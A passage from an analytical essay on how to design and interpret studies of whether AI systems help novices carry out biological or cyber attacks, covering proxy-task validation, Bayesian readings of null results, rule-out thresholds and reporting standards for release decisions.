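Doctors had relied on a correlation across patients between the surrogate and the true outcome, which can't show what happens to the outcome when a treatment changes the surrogate. In 2000, Marc Buyse and colleagues proposed a more relevant check of whether, across many trials, the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the true outcome most. This check still requires trials that measured the true outcome, such as deaths, and researchers who study misuse have no such trials.

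### When a better plan means a better attack

In a planning study, Z is access to AI, S is the plan's score and T is whether the attack succeeds. The score is a valid surrogate only if AI affects the attack's success entirely through the plan, and the score captures everything about the plan that affects success. If so, attackers whose plans have the same score should succeed equally often with or without AI.

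Here are three ways the same planning result could turn out, with invented numbers:

| | Without AI | AI affects only the plan | AI also helps carry it out | AI's plans only look better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring plans | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Success with a high-scoring plan | 10% | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| Success with a low-scoring plan | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Overall success | 2.8% | 6.4% | 13.2% | 2.8% |
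| Uplift ratio | | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

In all three cases, the graders would see the share of high-scoring plans triple. The true uplift could be zero or nearly fivefold, and researchers could not tell which by recruiting more participants or using better graders for the same plans. Prentice's condition holds only in the first case.

The second case is likely whenever attackers can keep using the AI system after they finish planning, for example to find out why a step failed. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), a study unrelated to misuse, provides some evidence for the third case. In it, 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and others by a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the scores for expected effectiveness. The model's ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13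 once researchers had tried them, while the experts' ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78, so the model's ideas scored higher before the test and lower after it.

The final difference of 0.65 was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the model's ideas were worse. But the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on every measure. Knowing whether the model or an expert wrote an idea could have improved a prediction of its later score from its first score, which Prentice's condition rules out. The result may not carry over to misuse studies, where a person chooses which of the model's suggestions to keep. The second round of scores was also still reviewers' opinion.

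### Comparing tasks by their features

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that performance on a proxy task often fails to predict real decisions, especially when people work with AI. They cite *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which raised the problem for AI systems that explain their answers. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing proxies against other tasks.

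Researchers would start by comparing the scores of people alone, the AI alone, and people with AI on each task. This gives both the uplift ratio and a "synergy ratio", which is the score of people with AI divided by the higher of the other two scores. The synergy ratio is above 1 only if people with AI do better than either alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for example, it was about 0.5, because the best model alone scored nearly twice as high as novices with AI. With a ratio that low, the proxy may mainly reflect how well people pass on the model's answers, so it is poor evidence about a task where they have to act on those answers.

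The next step is to describe every task with a list of numbers. The paper's example uses 18 features in four groups:

- the thinking involved, such as complexity and time horizon
- the knowledge required, such as biology or programming
- the resources required, such as tools and coordination
- the risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity and how much harm it could do

A formula turns the lists for two tasks into a similarity score, giving more weight to the features that matter most in the field.

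Finally, researchers would check whether results on the proxy predict results on safe tasks that are similar but distinct. The prediction has to work out of sample, on tasks not used to fit it. The suggested pass mark is an R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in results that the prediction accounts for, so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Researchers would apply a proxy's results to less similar tasks, including the dangerous one, only if the proxy passed this test.

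In the example Vaccaro and colleagues work through, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which a further formula converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the numbers in that formula for illustration. With the same numbers, a proxy with zero similarity to its target would have a 68% chance of being valid, so the 88% is not evidence in favour of the proxy.

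### What a passing proxy would show

An R² just above 0.25 leaves almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Suppose uplift varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A proxy that barely passes would reduce the typical error from 10 points, the error from always guessing the average, to 8.7. If that proxy predicts an uplift of 5 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −12 to +22, which is too wide a range for a company to safely base a release decision on.

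The paper's appendix sets a much lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on proxies and uplift on targets. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.06, so using the proxy would reduce the typical error from 10 points to 9.7. A proxy could therefore pass the appendix's test and fail the main text's. The appendix justifies its figure by the standards of behavioural science, where a weak predictor can still support a theory. For a release decision, the threshold should depend on how large an error would be tolerable.

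The printed similarity formula also needs correcting, because doubling all the weights halves the score even though the tasks and the relative importance of their features haven't changed. The standard cosine formula, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, would avoid this. With equal weights, it gives the two tasks in the example a similarity of 0.90.

Even with a corrected formula, the last step would still be extrapolation. In the worked example, the proxy and the target differ by at most 0.2 on each of the first 14 features, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on all four risk features. This gap will be typical, because researchers choose proxies for their low risk. Every task they can use to check a prediction will also be safe, so they will never learn whether the prediction still works as the risk features change. The prediction might still work if those features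 have little effect on how much AI helps. But an attacker whose task is easy for others to detect has to work in secret, perhaps without suppliers or advisers, and this could change how much AI helps.

The target in the example is also only a written plan. Even if the proxy predicted it perfectly, researchers would still have to show that better plans lead to more successful attacks.

Collecting the data would be a large project, since 20 pairs of tasks would require 40 uplift measurements. Even with that many, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Each measurement is also uncertain. The paper's review of published evaluations includes two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in which people drafted plans to acquire a biological weapon. One found an uplift ratio of 2.1 and the other 1.5. If repeating a proxy with the same model gives such different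 results, the proxy can't precisely predict uplift on other tasks.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, objects that the framework treats tasks as separate units. An attacker could use AI to split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, and would keep working with it for weeks. The point about splitting is stronger than the one about duration, because the 18 features already include time horizon, but none records whether a mistake in one piece spoils the next.

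The framework is still worth trying, mainly as a way to reject bad proxies. If uplift on a written plan for a harmless project doesn't predict uplift on carrying out that project, there is no reason to trust written plans as a proxy for a dangerous one. Passing would give a proxy some support, and no proxy in the studies described so far has passed such a test. The first pairs tested should match a cheap measure, such as a question set, with an expensive one, such as laboratory work, because developers rely most on the cheap measures.

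### Question sets and laboratory work in 2025

Two of the studies described earlier come close to such a pair, since both gave novices the leading models of mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a ratio of 4.16 on question sets, while Hong and colleagues estimate about 1.4 for a typical laboratory task. It is tempting to conclude that question sets exaggerate uplift threefold, but the studies differed in almost everything except the models:

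| | Question sets | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Ten people, mostly from non-science backgrounds, for six of the eight sets; 47 programmers with science backgrounds for the other two | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, half from the biological sciences |
| Task | Solve a problem that an expert has written down | Find a method, choose materials and do the work by hand |
| Time | Up to 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Up to 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks |
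| Success | A correct answer, often with no credit for a partly correct one | A sample or measurement that meets a set standard |
| Retries | One final answer | Unlimited attempts |
| Safeguards | On | Safety classifiers off |
| Reported figure | Odds ratio | Ratio of success rates, from an unplanned analysis |

The gap narrows when both figures are on the same scale. If 5% of answers are correct without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 means that AI makes people about 3.6 times as accurate, with an interval from roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The interval for the laboratory estimate is 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals barely overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, if ten people can represent novices in general.

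Different starting success rates explain some of the rest. More than half of the laboratory control group succeeded at growing cells, so AI could have raised that success rate by a factor of 1.8 at most. The AI group's success rate on that task was 13.6 percentage points higher, slightly more than the average gain of about 12 points on the question sets. Comparing differences instead of ratios would therefore suggest that AI helped about as much with growing cells as with answering questions.

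The tasks that few people could do without AI are a better comparison because a large ratio was possible on them. For assembling DNA, the confidence interval stops at 1.69, below the whole range for the question sets. The intervals for producing a virus and measuring RNA extend to 3.29 and 4.43, so those tasks are compatible with a gain as large as on some of the question sets. The clearest evidence that gains differ between the tasks and the question sets therefore comes only from DNA assembly, on which the models often gave wrong advice.

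Hong and colleagues suggest that novices do better on question sets partly because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice can paste such a question into a chatbot, but in a laboratory they have to notice that something is wrong and describe it without knowing the right words. This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two studies can't test it because they had different novices doing different tasks.

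### The same people on both instruments

A clean test would have the same people use both instruments, with the same models and rules. Researchers could choose six harmless laboratory procedures and write a set of questions about each. They would randomly assign AI access twice, once for the questions and again for the laboratory work, which creates four groups:

| | AI in the laboratory | No AI in the laboratory |
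|---|---|---|
| AI for the questions | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| No AI for the questions | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 would give the uplift on the questions, and comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4 would give the uplift in the laboratory. If the procedures with the largest uplift on the questions also had the largest uplift in the laboratory, the questions would have some value as a predictor.

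People might learn something useful for the laboratory by answering the questions. To test this, researchers could ask each person about a random three of the six procedures and check whether people did better at those three than at the others.

The same data would allow a version of Prentice's test. Researchers could check whether people in groups 1 and 4, who each kept the same tools throughout, did equally well in the laboratory if they had equal scores on the questions. They might not, because someone who scores 60% unaided probably knows more biology than someone who scores 60% with a chatbot. If they did not, a developer could not treat a score with AI as equivalent to the same score without it.

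Such a study would be expensive because it would need several hundred people if success rates were like those in 2025. But most of the cost is the laboratory work, which others already want to repeat with newer models. Asking participants in the next laboratory trial to spend a day answering questions and writing a plan would add little to its cost, and would show for the first time whether their answers or plans predict what they achieve in the laboratory.

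Cybersecurity researchers could run a more direct test, because their participants can carry out a plan on a practice network within days. All participants would plan an intrusion with AI, then a random half would lose access to AI before carrying out their plans. If the half that kept AI succeeded more often, AI would be helping participants carry out their plans, and studies that grade only plans would understate the uplift. The result would not settle the question for biology, where carrying out a plan depends on different skills.

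### Shared tasks and expert ratings

Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who want shared libraries of standard tasks for each field. Several organisations would contribute tasks, so no single team would have to pay for designing all of them. A library would make it easier to compare models over time and would supply the pairs of tasks that the framework needs. Some interviewees also want each step of a task to be scored separately.

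Researchers risk settling on what is easy to measure. A question set is easy to share, while a laboratory task requires equipment, safety approvals and staff. The easier tasks would accumulate results fastest, and each new study would have a reason to reuse them because only they allow comparison with earlier models. After a few years, researchers might treat these tasks as the standard without anyone having shown that they predict real performance. Researchers already favor such tasks. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, at least six of the nine entries asked people to write plans, do research or answer questions.

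Public tasks also become less useful over time, because participants can find them online and developers may train models on them, deliberately or not. A library could keep some tasks private and replace the rest on a schedule, retaining a few old ones so that new results can be compared with earlier ones.

Expert ratings could counteract the tendency to choose easy tasks. Surveying specialists before a study, as Expert A suggested, might reveal that a convenient task omits the most important step. But these ratings are predictions, and such predictions are often wrong. Experts and forecasters expected far more people to finish the laboratory sequence in 2025 than actually did. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science. Specialists may prefer the kind of task they know how to design, too.

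Specialists' ratings of a proxy would be more useful as predictions that researchers can check. Researchers could ask, "If AI raises the share of workable plans by 20 percentage points, how much will it raise the share of people who finish the harmless version of the project?" This would replace asking specialists to rate a written plan as a proxy on a scale of 1 to 5. Each specialist would answer independently. Researchers could then run the harmless version to see whose predictions were accurate, and give those specialists' judgement more weight on dangerous tasks that nobody can run. Accuracy on harmless projects might not carry over to dangerous ones, but it is a better reason to trust a specialist than seniority.

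A library should publish these predictions beside each task, along with any evidence that the task predicts performance on a more realistic one. It should also list the important steps that it has no task for. Funders could then pay for the missing tasks, which are likely to be expensive ones that no single team has a reason to build.

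## What positive and null results can support

Nobody has yet shown that a proxy task predicts success at a real attack, but developers still have to decide whether to release their models. Zhang notes that uplift trials increasingly inform these decisions, although evaluators often reveal little about how they ran their tests. Whether a trial provides enough evidence depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

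### From one task to a release decision

The claims below run from narrow to broad. Each one needs its own premises as well as everything above it in the table.

| Claim | Extra premises |
|---|---|
| This model helped these people on this task | Random assignment worked, the scoring was fair, and chance doesn't explain the gap |
| It would help such people on this pathway | The proxy task predicts the dangerous one, attackers resemble the participants, and no untested step stops them all |
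| It raises attack success overall | Attackers would take this pathway, or gain as much on others, and don't already have a route that works as well |
| It is safe, or unsafe, to release | Estimates of how many people would try, how much harm they would do and how well safeguards work, plus a judgement about how much risk is acceptable |

A careful summary limits its claim to the participants and tasks studied. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the trial's most demanding measure. The broader claim that "AI can't help beginners make a virus" is about a pathway, and it would require evidence that any effect was too small to matter and that AI would not help beginners more if they had longer than the trial's eight weeks.

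Readers can also overinterpret positive results. The published summary of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a "substantial narrowing of the barrier to expert-level biological knowledge". That description is fair if "knowledge" means answering difficult questions correctly, but the result doesn't show that AI has narrowed the barrier to an attack.

Broad claims of safety are harder to support than broad claims of danger. Researchers can show that AI makes attackers more dangerous by finding one pathway on which it helps them do better than they already can, but showing that it doesn't would require finding no such gain on any plausible pathway. Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single uplift study can settle whether a system is safe, and that policy should rest on several studies with different designs.

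### What a null result does to a belief

In the Active Site trial, the p-value for the main outcome was 0.759, as Hong and colleagues report. This doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI is useless, because a p-value already assumes that AI has no effect. To work out how likely it is that AI helps, a reader also needs a starting belief, which Bayes' rule then updates:

belief after a null = (starting belief × chance of a null if AI helps) ÷ (total chance of a null)

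Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially sees a 30% chance that an AI system triples the odds of success on some pathway (an odds ratio of 3) and a 70% chance that it has no effect. The trial has 73% power, the figure Hong and colleagues calculated for an effect of this size, so it would miss the effect 27% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would correctly find none 95% of the time, because its false-positive rate is 5%.

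If the effect has to appear on the tested pathway, the calculation is:

- AI helps, and the trial misses it: 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.081
- AI doesn't help, and the trial finds nothing: 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665
- Belief after the null: 0.081 ÷ (0.081 + 0.665) = 0.109, or about 11%

Now suppose there is only a 40% chance (also invented) that the tested pathway is one where the effect appears. In the other 60% of cases, AI helps somewhere else and the trial finds nothing 95% of the time:

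- Chance of a null if AI helps: 0.4 × 0.27 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.678
- AI helps, and the trial finds nothing: 0.30 × 0.678 = 0.203
- Belief after the null: 0.203 ÷ (0.203 + 0.665) = 0.234, or about 23%

The same trial with the same result has lowered the belief by 19 percentage points in one case and by 7 in the other. Here are some variations, all starting from 30%:

| Evidence | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
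| Null; the effect must appear on the tested pathway | 11% |
| Null; 40% chance that it appears there | 23% |
| Null; 40% chance, in a trial too large to miss the effect | 20% |
| Nulls on two pathways, each with a separate 40% chance | 18% |
| Positive result; 40% chance | 73% |

When the main doubt is whether the study covered enough pathways, adding participants is a poor use of money. Even with an unlimited number of extra participants, a null result would lower the belief that AI helps on some pathway only from 23% to 20%, whereas a second null trial of the original size on a different pathway would lower it to 18%. A positive result changes this belief much more than a null does, because finding that AI helps on one pathway is enough to support it.

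A null result is also evidence only about effects the trial could have detected. The Active Site trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. If someone thought an effect of that size was 30% likely, a null result should lower their estimate only to about 22%, even assuming that the effect would have to appear on the tested pathway.

Calling the result "null" also discards some information. Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, which is stronger evidence against a tripling of the odds than a result just short of significance would be. Using those counts lowers the 11% to about 7%, but the 23% only to 22%.

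Readers can replace the invented numbers with their own. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the tested pathway is the right kind gets about 15%. Two people who disagree about the result can then see whether they disagree about the trial or the pathway.

Researchers also choose the false-positive rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, because early mistakes in a young field can set precedents. In the example with the 40% chance, that threshold would make a positive result more convincing (93% instead of 73%). But it would cut the trial's power to about 40%, and a null result would lower the belief only to 26%. The stricter threshold is sensible for a published claim that AI helps, but a developer looking for early warning shouldn't wait for evidence that strong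 before taking precautions.

### When uplift changes little

A positive result on one step may leave the overall danger unchanged. Suppose 100 novices attack a practice network without AI and another 100 attack it with AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the network | 50 | 90 |
| Spread through it | 10 | 18 |
| Lock the files | 0 | 0 |

Researchers who tested only entry would correctly report a gain of 40 percentage points at that step. But nobody in either group completes the attack, so end-to-end completion hasn't changed.

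The result still deserves some attention. Even after eighteen failures at the last step, the true success rate there could be as high as 15% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). AI also nearly doubled the number of people who reached that step. If a later model gave each of them a 50% chance of succeeding there, nine would complete the attack, compared with five if AI had never helped with entry.

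When the baseline is low, a ratio can make a small change look alarming. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, and a trained team's from 20% to 30%. The beginner's chance is multiplied by 5 and the team's by only 1.5. But if 20 beginners and 20 trained teams each tried once a year, AI would add, on average, one successful attack by a beginner every 125 years and two by trained teams every year. The beginners could still matter if many more of them tried or if each success did far more harm, but the ratio doesn't measure the number of attempts or the harm.

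The ratio of success rates is very imprecise when few people succeed. If three of 75 people succeed with AI and one of 75 without it, the ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 28.

Even a narrow confidence interval can give false assurance, because it covers only sampling error, which is how much the estimate might vary if researchers repeated the same study on similar people. It leaves out any difference between the proxy task and the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial finds an uplift of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of 6, and that uplift on the real task could differ from uplift on the proxy by 15 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the combined margin is √(6² + 15²), or about 16 points. Quadrupling the number of participants would halve the sampling margin to 3 points but reduce the combined margin only to about 15.

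### Ruling a risk in or out

In the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues, crossing a "rule-in" threshold gives high confidence that a model has a dangerous capability, and crossing a "rule-out" threshold gives high confidence that it doesn't. In one example, a developer treats a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test as strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, because the test is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only slight evidence of that ability and calls for more testing.

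Researchers who want to rule out a danger should make the task easier than a real attack, with trained users, unrestricted models, supplied materials and plenty of time. If hardly anyone succeeds with AI even then, few attackers should succeed in harder conditions. This conclusion depends on the AI group's success rate rather than on uplift, which can be small on an easy task merely because the control group does well. Researchers who want to show that a danger is real should make the task at least as hard as the attacker's, so that favourable conditions can't explain success. The Active Site trial was easier than an attack in some ways and harder in others, so it isn't ideal for either purpose.

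Ruling out uplift also requires deciding how much uplift would matter. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests equivalence testing, in which researchers set a margin beforehand and claim that any effect is negligible only if the confidence interval falls inside it. For a misuse study, the relevant limit is the upper one. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the difference in completion rates ran up to 6.9 percentage points, which would have ruled out an uplift of 15 points but not one of 5.

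A smaller margin requires many more participants. If AI had no effect and 6.6% of each group succeeded, researchers would need roughly 45 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 15 percentage points, and about 390 per group for the same chance of ruling out 5 points.

Until recently, developers could use question sets to rule out some risks because their models scored worse than biology experts. Righetti writes in his METR post that models now outperform experts on most of these tests. A high score doesn't show that beginners could carry out an attack with a model's help, but it leaves the developer unable to rule that out with the test. Anthropic couldn't rule out this risk when it released Claude Opus 4, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

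Precaution can be reasonable even when a developer thinks uplift is fairly unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with real uplift would do ten times as much damage without safeguards as the safeguards would cost, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. They would then be worthwhile whenever the developer's belief in uplift is above 10%. In the worked example, a null result lowers that belief to either 11% or 23%, so the developer should keep the safeguards in both cases.

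Precaution can become permanent, because a developer can always say that it hasn't ruled out uplift on some untested pathway. This is a problem because safeguards have drawbacks, such as refusing to answer legitimate scientists. A similar problem arises when a developer always finds a reason why a positive result doesn't count. The remedy in both cases is for the developer to say beforehand what evidence would change its decision.

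Developers also need time to build safeguards. Righetti says recent systems for blocking dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so he wants companies to have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them. Using the safeguards early would also reveal where they block harmless work.

### Regular trials and reversible releases

A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a laboratory trial. Righetti therefore proposes checking developers' cheaper tests against a laboratory trial about twice a year.

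The plan requires release decisions to be at least partly reversible, so that a developer can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes between trials are too high or the next trial is too far away.

The delay in getting results could be a serious problem. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results six months later, in February 2026. If trials ran twice a year, a model that came out just after one began could wait six months for the next, two more for that trial to run, and another six for the results. The developer would then be checking its release decision 14 months after the model came out. Experienced teams could work faster and share early results privately, and Righetti suggests that in critical periods researchers could recruit new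 participants continuously as models come out. Tightening safeguards later can't undo an attack that has already happened or take back what a user has learned.

Running two trials a year would also be a slow way to validate an inexpensive question set. After three years, researchers would have only six results to compare with question-set scores, and even an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.98. They would learn faster if each trial included several tasks, each with a matching question set. The regular trials are still worth running because they would detect a large jump in beginners' success long before researchers could use them to validate a question set.

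### What a reader needs to know

Expert D, one of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed, complained that developers' model reports often make it hard to tell what happened in an uplift study. Readers may not know whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise. California and New York have passed laws requiring public reports of safety evaluations, but reports that omit such details are of little use.

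Readers can draw on two detailed standards. STREAM has 28 criteria for question sets and similar tests of models alone, with preliminary advice on uplift studies in an appendix. *Principles and Guidelines* has 33 guidelines for randomized trials. A reader can judge an inference without all 61 items, but needs enough of them to check the premises behind each claim.

To check whether the model helped participants on the task, readers need to know how many people were in each group, how many dropped out and how many succeeded, along with the confidence interval and any rule violations. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to report scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with AI, as well as uplift ratios. Developers should also report the raw counts so that readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference.

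To extend the result to a pathway, readers need to know how the researchers chose the task and how it differs from the dangerous task it stands in for. They also need to know who took part, what training participants had in using AI, which model versions the study used, and whether the safeguards were on.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose how much each piece of evidence contributed to a release decision, whether anyone disagreed, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. In some past releases, staff had only hours or days. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that researchers should declare any support from the company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models.

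Researchers should also share their data where they safely can, so that others can reanalyse it. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. The Active Site team's two analyses also differed, giving ratios of 0.79 and 1.32 for the same outcome.

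Meeting these standards doesn't make a study good. STREAM grades the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a useless proxy task. Nobody has yet tested whether following *Principles and Guidelines* improves research.

### Interpreting the results before they exist

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered these criteria before the tests. In their example, a developer tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices.

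Registering a rule in advance lets people criticise it while it can still be changed. An increase in beginners' success from 1% to 20% would be alarming, but 19 points is too small to meet this rule's condition on uplift. Even an uplift of 80 points wouldn't raise the risk level unless two other conditions also held. A better rule would let a sufficiently large uplift trigger safeguards by itself.

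For a repeat of the laboratory trial, a developer might register something like this (the thresholds are invented):

| Result for completing all the core tasks | Interpretation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval is below +5 points, and under 10% of the AI group succeed | Little uplift for such beginners on these tasks | Keep current safeguards and test a different pathway |
| The interval includes both zero and +5 points | Unresolved | Keep precautionary safeguards and enlarge the trial |
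| The whole interval is above zero but includes +5 points | Some uplift of uncertain size | Strengthen safeguards while gathering more evidence |
| The whole interval is above +5 points | Substantial uplift on these tasks | Apply the strictest safeguards |
| Almost nobody succeeds in either group | A floor effect: a large absolute gain is unlikely, but AI could still have doubled a tiny success rate | Repeat with a longer deadline or intermediate outcomes |

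The floor effect needs its own row, which should take priority over the first row, because otherwise a developer could treat a null result on a task that was too hard as proof of safety.

*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends that researchers write down how they expect AI to help and how it might fail to help. For example, participants might not use it, or might follow its mistaken advice. If researchers plan to measure whether these failures happen, they can tell after a null result whether the model gave poor advice or people ignored good advice. A newer model might fix the first problem without affecting the second.

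### Hazardous detail

Some of the information readers need could also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details if they share those details with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favour tiered access, in which the public gets a summary and vetted reviewers see more.

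Such a statement is useful only if the reviewer says what they checked. For example, a reviewer could write, "We compared the task with the threat model, found that the task omitted one major step, and think the result probably understates uplift." Readers could then judge the inference without learning which step was omitted. They could learn almost nothing from a reviewer who confirmed only that they had received the full protocol.

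Publishing the results can also be hazardous. A table of uplift at each step of an attack would show attackers where to use AI, so researchers may have to publish only an overall figure and restrict access to the rest. But if reviewers withhold positive results more often than null results, the published studies will make AI look less dangerous than it is, even if each one is accurate.

Researchers could limit that bias by publicly registering every trial before it begins, listing the number of participants, the general subject and the date results are due. If the results stayed secret, readers would at least know that a study was missing, and a reviewer with access to them could say whether including the study would change the overall conclusion.
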